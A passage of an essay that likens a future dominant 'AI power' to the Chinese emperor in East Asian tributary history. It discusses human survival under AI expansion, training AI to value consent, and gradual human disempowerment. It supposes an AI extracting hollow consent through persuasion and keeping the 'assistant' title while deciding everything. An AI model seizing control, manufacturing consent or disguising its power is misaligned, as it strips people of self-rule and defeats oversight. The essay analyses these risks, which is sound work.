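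Redwood Research explains why sparing humans might take more than a little of an AI power's resources. Industrial expansion might boil the oceans or dismantle the planet, and humans would die unless the AI power cared enough to keep them alive. It would have to accept delays and detours as well as give up the sunlight. Slight concern for humans might be enough, depending on how fast the AI power wanted to expand and how much humans were in the way.

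Developers might do better by training AI to value human consent. In the model, this would lower the value of direct rule, because the AI power would gain less from territory taken without consent. Such training would be the closest equivalent to Kang's idea that both sides accept the rules. It also gives humans an influence that Korean officials never had, since those officials could only appeal to an emperor's values after other people had formed them.

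However, consent can be hollow, as it was when the remains of the Trần court petitioned Zhang Fu, the conquering general, for annexation in 1407. A highly persuasive AI power could obtain much more convincing petitions. For consent to be real, the AI power would need to care whether people had decided freely, and would have to leave them alone long enough to decide.

If an AI power did hold such values, the Korean habit of praising the emperor to make him behave well might work on it. People could remind it of the principles its makers had trained it on, and of its own earlier promises. Joseon's clearest successes with this method came when the Ming had little to lose, and a very rich AI power would have little to lose from granting most human requests. But the method works only on a superior who wants to live up to the praise, so it can strengthen a small concern for humans but can't create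 one.

Humans could survive without having any power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans live on indefinitely but AI systems decide everything important. The AI systems might leave people free to run their towns and families, but this wouldn't count as self-rule, because the AI systems could take that freedom back at any time.

### Deference that becomes obedience

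Korean and Vietnamese kings deferred to the Chinese emperor in words, gifts and ceremonies, but mostly made their own decisions. People may do the opposite with AI, keeping the titles and ceremonies of government but handing over the decisions because AI makes them better or faster.

No single step would look like submission. It would be sensible for a minister to follow an AI system's advice on the budget, and he would have to explain himself if he ignored it and things went wrong. After enough years, few officials would have the experience to judge the advice or know how to use their right to refuse it. The chieftains of south-western China lost power in a similar way, through a series of rules that were each tolerable.

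Some of the measures meant to protect self-rule could speed this up. Forethought advises middle powers to use frontier AI as widely as possible, because AI companies would then lose more by cutting them off. But the countries would lose more too. A government that could not function without a foreign company's AI could be relied on to obey, like a king who needed the emperor's seal.

Humans may also be slow to notice the change, because AI systems now hold the lower rank. They are property, and their makers train them to follow instructions. Goldstein expects many people to keep seeing AI as a docile servant even after it can act for itself. An AI power would not need to demand that anyone bow to it, and might prefer to keep the title of assistant. Similarly, the Qing continued to recognise only the Lê kings as Kings of An Nam while the Nguyễn lords ran the southern half of the country.
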